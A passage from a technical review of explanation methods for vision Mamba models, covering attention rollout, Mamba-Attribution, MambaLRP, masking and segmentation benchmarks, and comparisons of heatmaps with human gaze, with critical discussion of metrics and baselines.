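| Receiving token | From patch 1 | From class token | From patch 2 |
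|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1, block 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Class token, block 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Patch 2, block 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Class token, block 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the last row by each patch's column in block 1 gives the rollout scores:

patch 1: 0.6·1 + 1·0.2 + 0.1·0 = 0.80

patch 2: 0.6·0.9 + 1·0.2 + 0.1·1 = 0.84

Raw attention scores patch 1 at 0.40 and patch 2 at 0.15. Rollout reverses their order because most of patch 2's score, 0.54, reaches the class token through patch 1.

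For transformers, Abnar and Zuidema also rescale the rows after adding the identity. Every row of the result then sums to one, so its entries are shares. Ali and colleagues leave out this step, and the scan's weights do not sum to one, so the result depends on their size. If they are small, products of several weights are negligible and R is close to I + Σ A_λ, which ranks the patches exactly as raw attention does. If they are large, paths through many blocks dominate. Negative weights complicate the result further because two paths can cancel, and a path through two negative weights counts as positive.

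Rollout is an approximation even for transformers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) lists value projections, output projections, normalisation and feed-forward networks among the parts that rollout leaves out. In Vim, rollout also omits the gate and the convolution. The identity matrix gives the residual path a weight of 1 however large the old vector is relative to the scan's contribution.

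### Adding class gradients

Raw attention and rollout give the same heatmap for every class. To get a class-specific heatmap, Ali and colleagues adapted Transformer-Attribution, a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. For each attention head, the original method takes the gradients of the class score with respect to the attention weights and multiplies them entry by entry with relevance scores propagated backwards from the output. It then sets negative products to zero, averages over heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies across layers as in rollout.

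Mamba-Attribution replaces the relevance scores with the hidden attention weights, which gave better maps in Ali and colleagues' experiments. It also takes the gradient at the output of the whole Mamba block, so that the gate has an effect. For each block,

B_λ = I + (G_λ ⊙ A_λ)⁺

where G_λ is the gradient averaged over channels, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The heatmap is the class token's row of the product of all B_λ.

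This is a looser link between weights and class than in the original method. Since y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j, the gradient with respect to a single weight is

∂s/∂α_ij = (∂s/∂y_i) x_j

where s is the class score. It has a separate value for each pair of positions and includes the input x_j. The gradient at a block's output has only one value per position and channel. The published formula does not specify whether this value scales a row or a column of A_λ, and the choice matters. If it scales rows, all patches in the class token's row get the same factor, so within one block the class can affect their order only by determining whether the positive or the negative weights survive. If it scales columns, the last block contributes nothing from the patches, because Vim reads only the class token there and the gradient at every other position is zero.

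Averaging the gradients and weights over channels before multiplying them also loses information. Suppose the gradient and weight are both 1 in one channel and both −1 in another. Their product is 1 in each channel, but the gradients and weights each average to zero, so the patch gets a value of zero in the map.

### Masking pixels in order of relevance

Ali and colleagues ran the first test of heatmaps made from hidden attention, using the ImageNet validation set. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in each image and measured the area under the accuracy curve. When the most relevant pixels are blacked out first, a good heatmap should make accuracy fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. When the least relevant are blacked out first, accuracy should fall slowly, so a larger area is better. They ran the same tests on ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, with the original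 versions of the methods. The last column gives the difference between the unrounded scores.

| Heatmap | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, Vim | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 |
| Raw attention, ViT | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| Rollout, Vim | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 |
| Rollout, ViT | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Attribution, Vim | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 |
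| Attribution, ViT | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 |

When the most relevant pixels are masked first, Vim scores better than ViT for raw attention and rollout, while ViT scores better for attribution. When the least relevant pixels are masked first, ViT scores better for all three. Ali and colleagues suggest that Vim may be more sensitive to black patches. Its accuracy would then fall faster whichever pixels were masked first, which would improve its score in the first test and worsen it in the second.

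Such a general sensitivity has less effect on the difference between the two areas. A random ranking would give a difference of about zero, so the Vim heatmaps contain information about which pixels matter. By this measure, rollout works about equally well on both models, while ViT's raw attention and attribution maps are better than Vim's. Class gradients improve the difference by almost ten points over rollout in ViT but do not improve it in Vim.

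Ali and colleagues warn against using these scores to decide which model is more explainable, because the metrics are meant for comparing methods on the same model. Even that comparison needs a suitable baseline. A fixed map that always highlighted the middle of the picture might also do well, since photographs often show their subject there. Ali and colleagues include neither this baseline nor a random ranking in their image tests, although they do include a random ranking in one of their text experiments.

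### Better maps or a more robust model

Wolf and colleagues repeated the tests on Vim-S with their extended matrix, which includes the convolution, the activation function and the gate. The model was the same, so any change in the scores must come from the maps.

| Heatmap from the extended matrix | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 13.3 | 47.7 | 34.4 |
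| Rollout | 12.8 | 50.0 | 37.2 |
| Attribution | 11.4 | 51.3 | 40.0 |

All six scores are better than ViT's. Vim's weak results when the least relevant pixels were masked first were therefore due at least partly to what the original matrix left out. A general sensitivity to black patches cannot explain why raw attention's score rose from 34.0 to 47.7.

It may still affect the comparison with ViT. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) reports that with 10% of the 16×16-pixel patches dropped, accuracy was 97.4% for VMamba-T, 92.3% for ViT-T and 96.1% for ViT-S. VMamba was not unusually sensitive to missing patches at this level, but the result may not hold for Vim or for images that are mostly black.

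Ali and colleagues propose blurring patches instead of blacking them out. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that this choice can matter a great deal. They tested four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers, masking the most relevant pixels first and measuring the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. When they set pixels to zero, rollout on a small vision transformer scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM on the other three networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. The order reversed when they blurred the pixels instead.

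Zero was a natural fill value for wafer maps, where it stands for the background. In a photograph, it produces an unusual black square, and a network may respond to the square's edges as well as to the missing content. In Vim and VMamba, the square also changes the step sizes, and therefore the weights between other patches. A masking score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, heatmap and filling.

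### Overlap with object outlines

Ali and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn object outlines from the ImageNet-Segmentation dataset, using three measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on the correct side of the outline. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) here averages the overlap for the object and for the background. Mean average precision (mAP) depends on whether object pixels rank above background pixels. The last three rows are Wolf and colleagues' results.

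| Heatmap | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, Vim | 67.6 | 74.9 | 45.1 |
| Raw attention, ViT | 59.7 | 77.3 | 36.9 |
| Rollout, Vim | 71.0 | 80.8 | 51.5 |
| Rollout, ViT | 66.8 | 80.3 | 47.9 |
| Attribution, Vim | 74.7 | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| Attribution, ViT | 79.3 | 84.9 | 60.6 |
| Raw attention, Vim, extended matrix | 67.7 | 80.0 | 47.3 |
| Rollout, Vim, extended matrix | 76.4 | 83.9 | 58.5 |
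| Attribution, Vim, extended matrix | 79.6 | 86.4 | 62.5 |

In the ACL version, Ali and colleagues write that Vim also outperformed ViT with attribution, but in their table ViT scores higher on all three measures. The 2024 version describes the result correctly.

A blank map, which marks no pixels as object, gives a baseline for the mIoU scores. If objects cover 30% of the pixels, a blank map has an overlap of zero for the object and 70% for the background, which averages to 35%. ViT's raw attention scores 36.9%, so it may be only slightly better than a blank map at the chosen threshold. Its mAP is higher than Vim's, so it ranks the pixels better than its mIoU suggests.

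A heatmap can score better on overlap without scoring better on masking, so finding the object and finding the pixels that the prediction depends on are evidently different tasks. On Vim, rollout matches the outlines better than raw attention, with an mIoU of 51.5% against 45.1%, but accuracy falls faster when the pixels that raw attention ranks highest are removed first. On ViT, rollout improves the overlap by 11 points but leaves that masking score almost unchanged.

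Ali and colleagues justified their heatmap design choices mainly by overlap (mIoU), measured on the same images they used for the final comparison. For example, discarding the smallest 60% of weights before rollout lowered mIoU only from 51.5% to 50.7%, and discarding 80% lowered it to 49.0%. The strongest weights alone can outline most objects, but the experiment does not show whether the prediction depends on the weaker ones.

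Wolf and colleagues also used overlap to measure what each part of the block adds to the attribution map.

| Parts included in the matrix | mIoU |
|---|---|
| All parts | 62.5 |
| Without the activation function | 62.4 |
| Without the gate | 55.8 |
| Without the convolution | 50.6 |
| Scan only | 53.2 |

The convolution makes the largest difference, but the effects do not add up, since the scan alone scores higher than the matrix that lacks only the convolution. Wolf and colleagues observe that the convolution smooths the matrices. A smoother map fills in an object's outline more evenly, which could raise the overlap without making the map more faithful. Smoothing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the masking scores of the complete matrix also improved. However, there are no masking scores for the separate parts.

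### Patches near the class token

When Ali and colleagues averaged the class token's weights over the test images, patches close to the token in the sequence had the most influence. This was true for a model with the token in the middle and for one with it at the start.

Decay along the scan would produce such a pattern even if every patch had the same content. With a constant decay factor of 0.95 per step, a patch next to a middle token has a weight of 0.95, while the first patch of the image, 98 steps away, has a weight below 0.01. The middle of the sequence falls between the seventh and eighth rows of the grid, so the bias should form a horizontal band, strongest at the right end of the seventh row and the left end of the eighth.

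If patches near the class token really do influence it more, a faithful heatmap should show this bias. But the same band then appears in every heatmap, and a viewer may mistake it for something the model found in the photograph. Because many photographs have their subject in the middle, the band could also raise the scores in both tests. Subtracting the average map from each heatmap would show what is specific to that image.

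Ali and colleagues suggest leaving the class token out of the sequence. VMamba avoids the problem differently, by averaging all positions.

### What rollout would need for VMamba

VMamba has no class token, and its matrices shrink from 3,136 rows and columns in the first stage to 49 in the last, so the matrices from all the blocks cannot be multiplied into a single product.

Jia and colleagues left out rollout for similar reasons when they tested Swin, a transformer whose grid also shrinks in four stages and whose classifier also averages over positions. They used Grad-CAM instead. Unlike Swin's windowed attention, VMamba's scans connect all positions, so a form of rollout is at least possible:

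ρ = (1/49) 1ᵀ P_4 D_3 P_3 D_2 P_2 D_1 P_1

Here P_s is the product of (I + M) over the blocks of stage s, where the matrix M combines the four scan routes and is averaged over channels. The matrix D_s maps the grid of stage s to the next stage's grid. For example, D_1 has 784 rows and 3,136 columns. If each new position averages a 2×2 square, each row contains four entries of 1/4. The row of ones on the left, divided by 49, represents VMamba's averaged readout. The result has one score for each position of the original 56×56 grid.

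Equal shares only crudely approximate the downsampling layers, which apply learned weights and change the number of channels. The formula also leaves out the feed-forward networks and the 3×3 convolutions, and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that omitting a convolution can make a map much worse. To make the map specific to a class, one could replace the equal weights on the left with w_c·z_i / 49, each final position's contribution to the class score. Ali and colleagues' scores do not apply to such a map, so it would need its own masking tests.

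RISE, which Jia and colleagues used as a control, avoids these difficulties because it treats the network as a black box and needs neither a class token nor a matrix. It covers random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability that the network still assigns to the class. With pixels set to zero, RISE scored about 0.1 on all four wafer networks, better than either rollout or Grad-CAM. It probably benefited from building its maps with the same kind of masking as the test.

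### Is attention an explanation?

Using attention weights as explanations was controversial before anyone applied the idea to Mamba. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that read a text in both directions with a recurrent network and then use attention to weight the words. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

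The weights met neither condition consistently. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Attention was similarly weakly correlated with the effect of leaving out a word. Shuffling the weights also often had little effect on the output, and Jain and Wallace could often find very different weights that changed it by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was practically the same.

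Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so the weights cannot be exchanged at will. Jain and Wallace had found new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may offer one of several explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

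Some proposed tests take the whole model into account. One replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones. On a news task, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could explain little of the model's performance. Another test compares the weights of models trained from different random starting points to measure how much they normally vary.

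Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded on several tasks, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They tested whether the new weights were equally informative by using them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights. They concluded that the original weights contain meaningful information, but conceded that their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation hesitate. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the imitation method did not produce different weights for question answering and language inference, so the outcome depends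 on the task.

Part of Jain and Wallace's criticism applies directly to Vim and VMamba. They suspected that the correlations were weak because the recurrent network had mixed the words before attention weighted them. In a simpler model without this mixing, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65. Each later block of a vision Mamba likewise receives vectors that earlier blocks have mixed. Rollout is meant to undo this mixing, but it uses channel averages and leaves out most of the nonlinear parts.

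The argument from alternative weights is harder to apply here. All entries of a hidden attention matrix follow from the same step sizes, B and C, so a scan may be unable to produce an arbitrary replacement matrix. Alternative weights would also have to reproduce Vim's 1,000 class scores, whereas most of the text models chose between only two classes, a task that leaves more room for alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is therefore at least as strong here, and a fair test would require training a second network.

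The Visa researchers came close to such a test when they retrained VMamba with other patch orders and obtained different maps at similar accuracy, but they did not check whether the networks agreed on individual images. Kousar and Zia's experiment on MambaVision resembles the test with equal weights. Freezing one block's scan coefficients hardly changed accuracy, so the image-specific part of that block's map can explain little of the model's overall performance.

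Masking tests Jain and Wallace's other condition, that the heatmaps agree with an independent measure of importance. The Vim heatmaps meet this condition to some degree, and those from the extended matrix meet it better. This supports using them to find influential regions, but it does not make them the only possible explanation of why the model chose a class.

### A use in protein research

Shirali and Narasimhan (2025), in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, applied hidden attention to protein docking. Docking programs generate many possible ways for two proteins to fit together, and PUMBA ranks these candidates. It converts the contact surfaces into images whose channels represent properties such as shape, charge and hydropathy, which describes how strongly a surface attracts or repels water. Separate Vim encoders process five groups of properties, and a final encoder combines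 the results. PUMBA uses Vim in place of the vision transformers in an earlier program, PIsToN, and generally ranked the candidates better. On the Dockground benchmark, its top-ranked candidate was acceptable in 32% of cases, compared with 15% for PIsToN.

To explain a score, Shirali and Narasimhan average the hidden attention over channels and layers, so their method is a form of raw attention. They then keep the pixels whose values stand out statistically. Their stated threshold is a z-score of at least −1.96, which would keep about 97.5% of normally distributed values, so they presumably meant +1.96.

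Shirali and Narasimhan support the maps with one example, a complex of two identical proteins. Both PUMBA and PIsToN gave hydropathy the most attention, and the highlighted parts of the surface were mostly water-repellent. They take this as confirmation that the model's attention is correct. The result is biologically plausible, but the two programs share their training data and input features, so their agreement is weak evidence. Shirali and Narasimhan report no masking test, which would remove the highlighted pixels and score the complex again to show whether the ranking depends on them. Changing the order of the five groups before the final encoder would show whether hydropathy stands out because of its content or its place in the sequence.

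## Relevance propagation and the comparison with human gaze

Researchers make heatmaps from hidden attention by taking weights inside the blocks and then trying to connect them to a class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of the score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers.

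### Sharing out a class score

In a linear model each input's contribution is simply its value times its weight. LRP extends this to deep networks, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* explains, so that the contributions still add up to the score. The basic rule for one layer is

R_i = Σ_k (x_i w_ik / Σ_m x_m w_mk) R_k

where x_i is an input of the layer, w_ik its weight in output k, and R_k the relevance that output k has received from the layers above. Suppose two inputs of 2 and 1 have weights of 3 and −1, so the output is 6 − 1 = 5. If this output has a relevance of 10, the inputs get 12 and −2. A negative value means that the input counted against the class.

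The total relevance is 10 before and after this step. *What is relevant in a text document?* uses the term "layer-wise conservation principle" for the requirement that the total stay the same from layer to layer. In practice, a little relevance is lost because constant terms in the layers receive a share that isn't assigned to any pixel.

Conservation keeps the total relevance constant during the backward pass, but it does not determine how that relevance is distributed across the image. A map that gave each of Vim's 196 patches an equal share of the class score would satisfy conservation without showing which patches influenced the score.

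### Where Mamba breaks conservation

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted relevance propagation to Mamba in *MambaLRP*. They started with gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the class score with respect to that input. For layers that only compute weighted sums, this gives the same result as the basic propagation rule. They then found three parts of the Mamba block where the total relevance changes.

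The activation function SiLU, y = x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function, is one component where gradient × input does not conserve relevance. For x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and y is 1.76. The derivative is 1.09, so gradient × input gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. The excess arises because the derivative includes the effect of x on σ(x). MambaLRP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.88 during the backward pass, which restores the total of 1.76.

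The selective scan has the same problem, because its coefficients depend on the patches. MambaLRP holds Ā, B̄ and C at the values computed for the image. The relevance of each state then splits between the previous state and the new input, in proportion to what each contributed. Each patch's share of an output is its hidden attention weight multiplied by its input, so within one scan MambaLRP and the hidden attention matrix both simplify by treating the coefficients as fixed.

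The block multiplies the scan output by a gate. Both factors depend on the input, and gradient × input assigns the whole product to each of them. Suppose the scan outputs 4 at patch 2, with 3 coming from patch 1 and 1 from patch 2 itself. The gate, which the block computes from patch 2 alone, is 0.5. The product is 2, and its relevance is also 2. MambaLRP gives half of this relevance to the scan and half to the gate. Treating the gate as a constant and giving all the relevance to the scan would also keep the total at 2.

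| Rule | To the scan | To the gate | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 4 |
| MambaLRP | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Gate as a constant | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |

The last two rules both conserve relevance but rank the patches in opposite orders. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the half-and-half rule because it keeps the direction of the gradient and did better in their masking tests.

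### Masking tests on Vim

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran these tests on Vim-S with ImageNet photographs. They set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, starting with either the most or the least relevant, recorded the score of the predicted class at each step, and measured the area between the two curves. Ali and colleagues had measured accuracy instead, so their published numbers are on a different scale. However, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also ran the original code for Ali and colleagues' heatmaps in their own test, so the two methods can be compared there.

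| Heatmap | Area between the curves (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.217 |
| Rollout | 2.427 |
| LRP without the three Mamba rules | 2.548 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. MambaLRP scores 76% higher than Mamba-Attribution, the better of the two heatmaps made from hidden attention. Gradient × input does no better than a random ranking.

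The comparison omits the heatmaps from Wolf and colleagues' extended matrix, which did much better than Ali and colleagues' heatmaps in masking tests on the same model. MambaLRP's lead over the best matrix-based heatmaps may therefore be much smaller than its lead in this comparison. The test may also favor MambaLRP, because the test sets pixels to zero and relevance measures contributions relative to zero.

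Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used this test to choose part of their method. For some layers, they considered a variant of the basic rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. They tried eight combinations, which scored between 4.196 and 4.715, and kept the best. Even the worst would have ranked first in the comparison, so this choice does not explain the method's lead.

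Removing one rule at a time shows how much each matters.

| Rules in use | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| All three | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 4.022 |
| Gate as a constant | 3.592 |
| Without the scan rule | 0.144 |

Removing only the scan rule lowers the score to 0.144, which makes it seem by far the most important of the three rules. But this drop is not a clean measure of what the scan rule contributes, because LRP without any of the three rules scored much better, at 2.548, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do not explain why.

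It is also surprising that the heatmap improves when the coefficients' response to the image is ignored, since that response is real. This may be because derivatives describe only small changes, while the test removes pixels completely. The derivative may also be mostly noise after 24 blocks. The result supports holding the coefficients fixed when ranking pixels for masking, but it does not show that their response to the image is unimportant.

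### What relevance covers beyond the matrix

MambaLRP covers the whole path from the pixels to the class score, which a hidden attention matrix does not, even in its extended form. It includes the linear layers that combine channels, the normalisation and the classifier's weights. At a residual connection, it divides the relevance between the old vector and what the block added according to their actual sizes, whereas rollout always gives the old vector a weight of 1.

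MambaLRP also keeps the channels separate until the end, which avoids the cancellation that a channel average can cause.

Relevance propagation produces only one map per image and class, with no record of which patch drew on which, so it cannot replace a block map for studying how the scan routes mix patches. Like the matrix, it also misses the effect of patches that erase others. In the earlier three-patch example, the scan rule gives patch 2 no relevance even when patch 2 erases most of patch 1. Patch 2 can receive relevance only by other routes, such as the gate or the residual connection.

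MambaLRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, and no matrices of quadratic size. On a language model with 130 million parameters, it took 0.43 seconds per text without optimised code, compared with 2.67 seconds for Mamba-Attribution.

The method also does not depend on a class token, so it is easier to adapt to VMamba than rollout is. Relevance would start from each final position's contribution to the class score. The four scan routes would receive relevance in proportion to their outputs. The final version of VMamba needs no rule for gates, but it would need a rule for the activation function in its feed-forward networks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested only one vision model, Vim, so a version for VMamba would need its own masking tests.

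In one example, MambaLRP marked a Chinese watermark on an ImageNet photograph as evidence for the predicted class. Removing the watermark and checking the class score would show whether the network relies on it.

### Comparing heatmaps with eye movements

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani and colleagues compared such heatmaps with records of where people looked. They used three sets of images:

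- Birds: photographs of 200 species. Twenty-five people without special knowledge of birds first compared two similar species, and then had three seconds to classify one photograph.
- Chest X-rays: 1,083 images labelled as normal, pneumonia or congestive heart failure. A single radiologist read all of them.
- Faces: 120 photographs of 40 people with happy, sad or neutral expressions. Twenty people looked at each face for three seconds without any task.

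The networks learned to classify the images without gaze data. Stefani and colleagues made heatmaps for ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM and two related methods, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. They used Transformer-Attribution for ViT-Base and MambaLRP for Vim-Base. Each heatmap shows the evidence for the class the network predicted.

To compare a heatmap with a gaze map, they set negative values to zero and rescaled both maps so that each sums to one. If P_u and Q_u are the shares of pixel u in the two maps, the chi-square similarity is

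1 − Σ_u (P_u − Q_u)² / (P_u + Q_u)

It ranges from −1 for maps that do not overlap to 1 for identical maps. Jensen-Shannon similarity also compares the shares pixel by pixel, but it uses logarithms to measure how far P and Q each diverge from their average, M = (P + Q)/2. Pearson correlation instead measures whether the pixels that are brighter than average in one map are also brighter than average in the other.

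The table gives the average scores on the test images.

| Images | Network and method | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-square | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Birds | ViT | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Vim, MambaLRP | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| X-rays | ViT | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
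| X-rays | Vim, MambaLRP | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Faces | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faces | ViT | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Vim, MambaLRP | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.11 |

On X-rays, Vim's maps have the highest similarity of all by the first two measures and no correlation with the gaze maps.

The Jensen-Shannon column needs a correction. The published formula defines the score as 1 minus the divergence in bits, but a chi-square score of 0.87 would then imply a Jensen-Shannon score of at least 0.94, not the reported 0.82. The numbers fit 1 minus the square root of the divergence computed with natural logarithms. Stefani and colleagues probably used the Jensen-Shannon function in SciPy, a Python library, which returns this square root by default. On this scale, two maps with no overlap score 0.17 instead of 0, so Vim's 0.34 on birds is even weaker than it looks.

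The two high X-ray scores are also not independent evidence, because a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.82 on this scale implies a chi-square score of at least 0.87. This follows from an inequality in *On Relations Between Tight Bounds for Symmetric f-Divergences and Binary Divergences* (2022).

### High similarity without correlation

A pair of maps with only four regions shows how the X-ray result can arise.

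| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze map | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Heatmap | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Flat map | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The gaze map and the heatmap agree on regions 1 and 4 and disagree on regions 2 and 3, so their Pearson correlation is zero. But no region's share differs between the maps by more than ten percentage points. Their Jensen-Shannon similarity is 0.90 on the SciPy scale, and their chi-square similarity is 0.96.

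The flat map contains no information about the image, but it scores even higher, at 0.93 and 0.98. This result extends beyond the example because both underlying divergences are convex, so random variation around a flat map can only increase them on average. Pearson correlation is undefined for a flat map because its values do not vary.

Something similar must have happened on the X-rays. A chi-square score of 0.87 means the two maps share at least 75% of their total intensity. If this shared part were concentrated in one area, such as the heart, both maps would be bright there and would correlate clearly. But the correlation is near zero, so most of the shared intensity must be spread almost evenly over the image.

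Stefani and colleagues interpret the combination differently, concluding that the model identifies the right region but that the brightness within it does not follow the gaze. They describe the scores as state-of-the-art localisation, but finding the region is easy if it covers most of the X-ray. They also say that Vim's X-ray maps look highly localised. Both descriptions could be true if the maps contain a few bright specks on a dim background that holds most of the total intensity.

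They do not report how a flat map would score. Another useful baseline would be to compare each heatmap with the gaze map of a different X-ray. If the similarity stayed near 0.82, the score would reflect the general layout of chest X-rays and gaze maps rather than anything the network detected in a particular patient's X-ray.

Vim's X-ray scores also changed more between training and test images than those of any other combination. The Jensen-Shannon similarity was 0.74 on the training images and 0.82 on the test images. Stefani and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in the propagation rule.

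### Sparse maps on birds and faces

Vim's low scores on birds and faces may have the opposite cause. Stefani and colleagues describe Vim's maps of faces as sparse points, while their gaze maps are smooth because they blur each point where a person looked.

Suppose people look evenly at a fifth of the image, and a heatmap puts all its intensity on scattered pixels that make up a tenth of that area. Every bright pixel lies where people looked, but the Jensen-Shannon similarity is only 0.28 on the SciPy scale, and the correlation is 0.29. Vim's scores on birds, 0.34 and 0.13, could therefore come from a map that mostly marks the bird, but they do not prove that Vim's map does so. Blurring all heatmaps to the same resolution before comparing them with gaze would help to separate the effect of where a map is bright from the effect of its texture.

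### A different visual logic?

Stefani and colleagues also compared the three networks' heatmaps with one another, using Grad-CAM to produce those for ResNet-50. The table shows the Pearson correlations on the test images.

| Pair | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 and Vim | 0.16 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| ViT and Vim | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

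They take Vim's low correlations as support for the hypothesis that Mamba operates on a "fundamentally different visual logic". But each architecture had its own explanation method, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the differences. Morrison, Mehra and Perer point out that earlier studies of this kind varied either the architecture or the explanation method, not both.

Changing only the explanation method can change the scores substantially. For the same ResNet-50 on the same X-rays, replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM raised the Jensen-Shannon similarity from 0.55 to 0.74 and more than doubled the correlation. The methods also differ in resolution. At the image size in the study, Grad-CAM produces a 14×14 map and the ViT method a 28×28 map, and both must be enlarged, while MambaLRP can assign relevance to single pixels.

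Only MambaLRP produces negative values, so setting them to zero affected only Vim. If a network finds evidence of 10 for a class and 8 against it, the class score is 2, but the map shows only the 10 once negative values are removed. People also look at evidence against a conclusion. A radiologist may examine a clear area of the lung because it is evidence against pneumonia. If a network used that area in the same way, the comparison with human gaze would not count the match.

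It is unclear which version of MambaLRP the study used. Stefani and colleagues say the method treats the gate as a constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues rejected that alternative after it scored 3.592, compared with 4.715 for the version they kept. If the code follows this description, Vim's maps are less faithful than they could have been.

Stefani and colleagues also trained the models differently. They froze all of Vim's parameters except the class token and the final layer, but trained ViT both with and without this freezing, which gives a useful comparison on the X-rays.

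| Network | Accuracy | Jensen-Shannon | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, fully trained | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ViT, mostly frozen | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Vim, mostly frozen | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |

Freezing moved ViT towards Vim's pattern of high similarity and no correlation, so at least part of that pattern may come from training rather than the state-space architecture. Stefani and colleagues suggest that freezing could make explanations of medical images more meaningful, but since correlation was lost, flatter maps could account for the higher similarity equally well.

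The networks' predictions provide evidence that does not depend on heatmaps. If Vim worked very differently from the other networks, it might make different mistakes, and averaging its class probabilities with those of another network should improve accuracy more than usual. On faces, ResNet-50 reached 99.3% with Vim and 99.1% with ViT, a difference of two images out of 980. On birds, ViT reached 88.5% with Vim and 88.7% with its own frozen version. Combining ResNet-50 with Vim on birds gave 82.2%, lower than either network alone. These results do not suggest that Vim is unusually different, though two networks can reach the same answers in different ways.

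A better test would apply the same method to all three networks. RISE would be suitable because it treats each network as a black box. If Vim's maps still differed from those of the other two networks, the architecture would be a more likely cause.

### Gaze as a standard

Even a perfect match with human gaze would show only that a map is plausible. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a network is not better because its heatmap resembles human behaviour, but they also describe the similarity scores as measuring the maps' fidelity. The X-ray results show why plausibility and fidelity should be kept separate. Vim misclassified 39 of the 107 test images, so more than a third of its maps explain a wrong diagnosis. Its maps still had the highest Jensen-Shannon similarity to the radiologist's gaze, while those of the most accurate network, the fully trained ViT, had the lowest.

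The gaze data also come from different activities. The radiologist was making a diagnosis, and the people looking at birds were searching for differences they had just seen. Those looking at faces had nothing to decide, whereas the networks had to choose between seven emotions. People mostly looked at the nose and the area around the eyes, while ResNet-50's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. If a network recognised a smile by the mouth, a faithful heatmap would highlight the mouth and so disagree with this gaze data.

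Stefani and colleagues ran no masking tests on their heatmaps. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had run such tests earlier, but on a smaller Vim and ordinary photographs, so their results cannot replace tests on this network and these X-rays. One could cover the regions that MambaLRP ranks highest on the X-rays and compare the change in the predicted class's score with the change from covering random regions. This would show whether the maps reflect what the network depends on, regardless of where the radiologist looked.

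## Tracing a video classifier's readout back to its tokens

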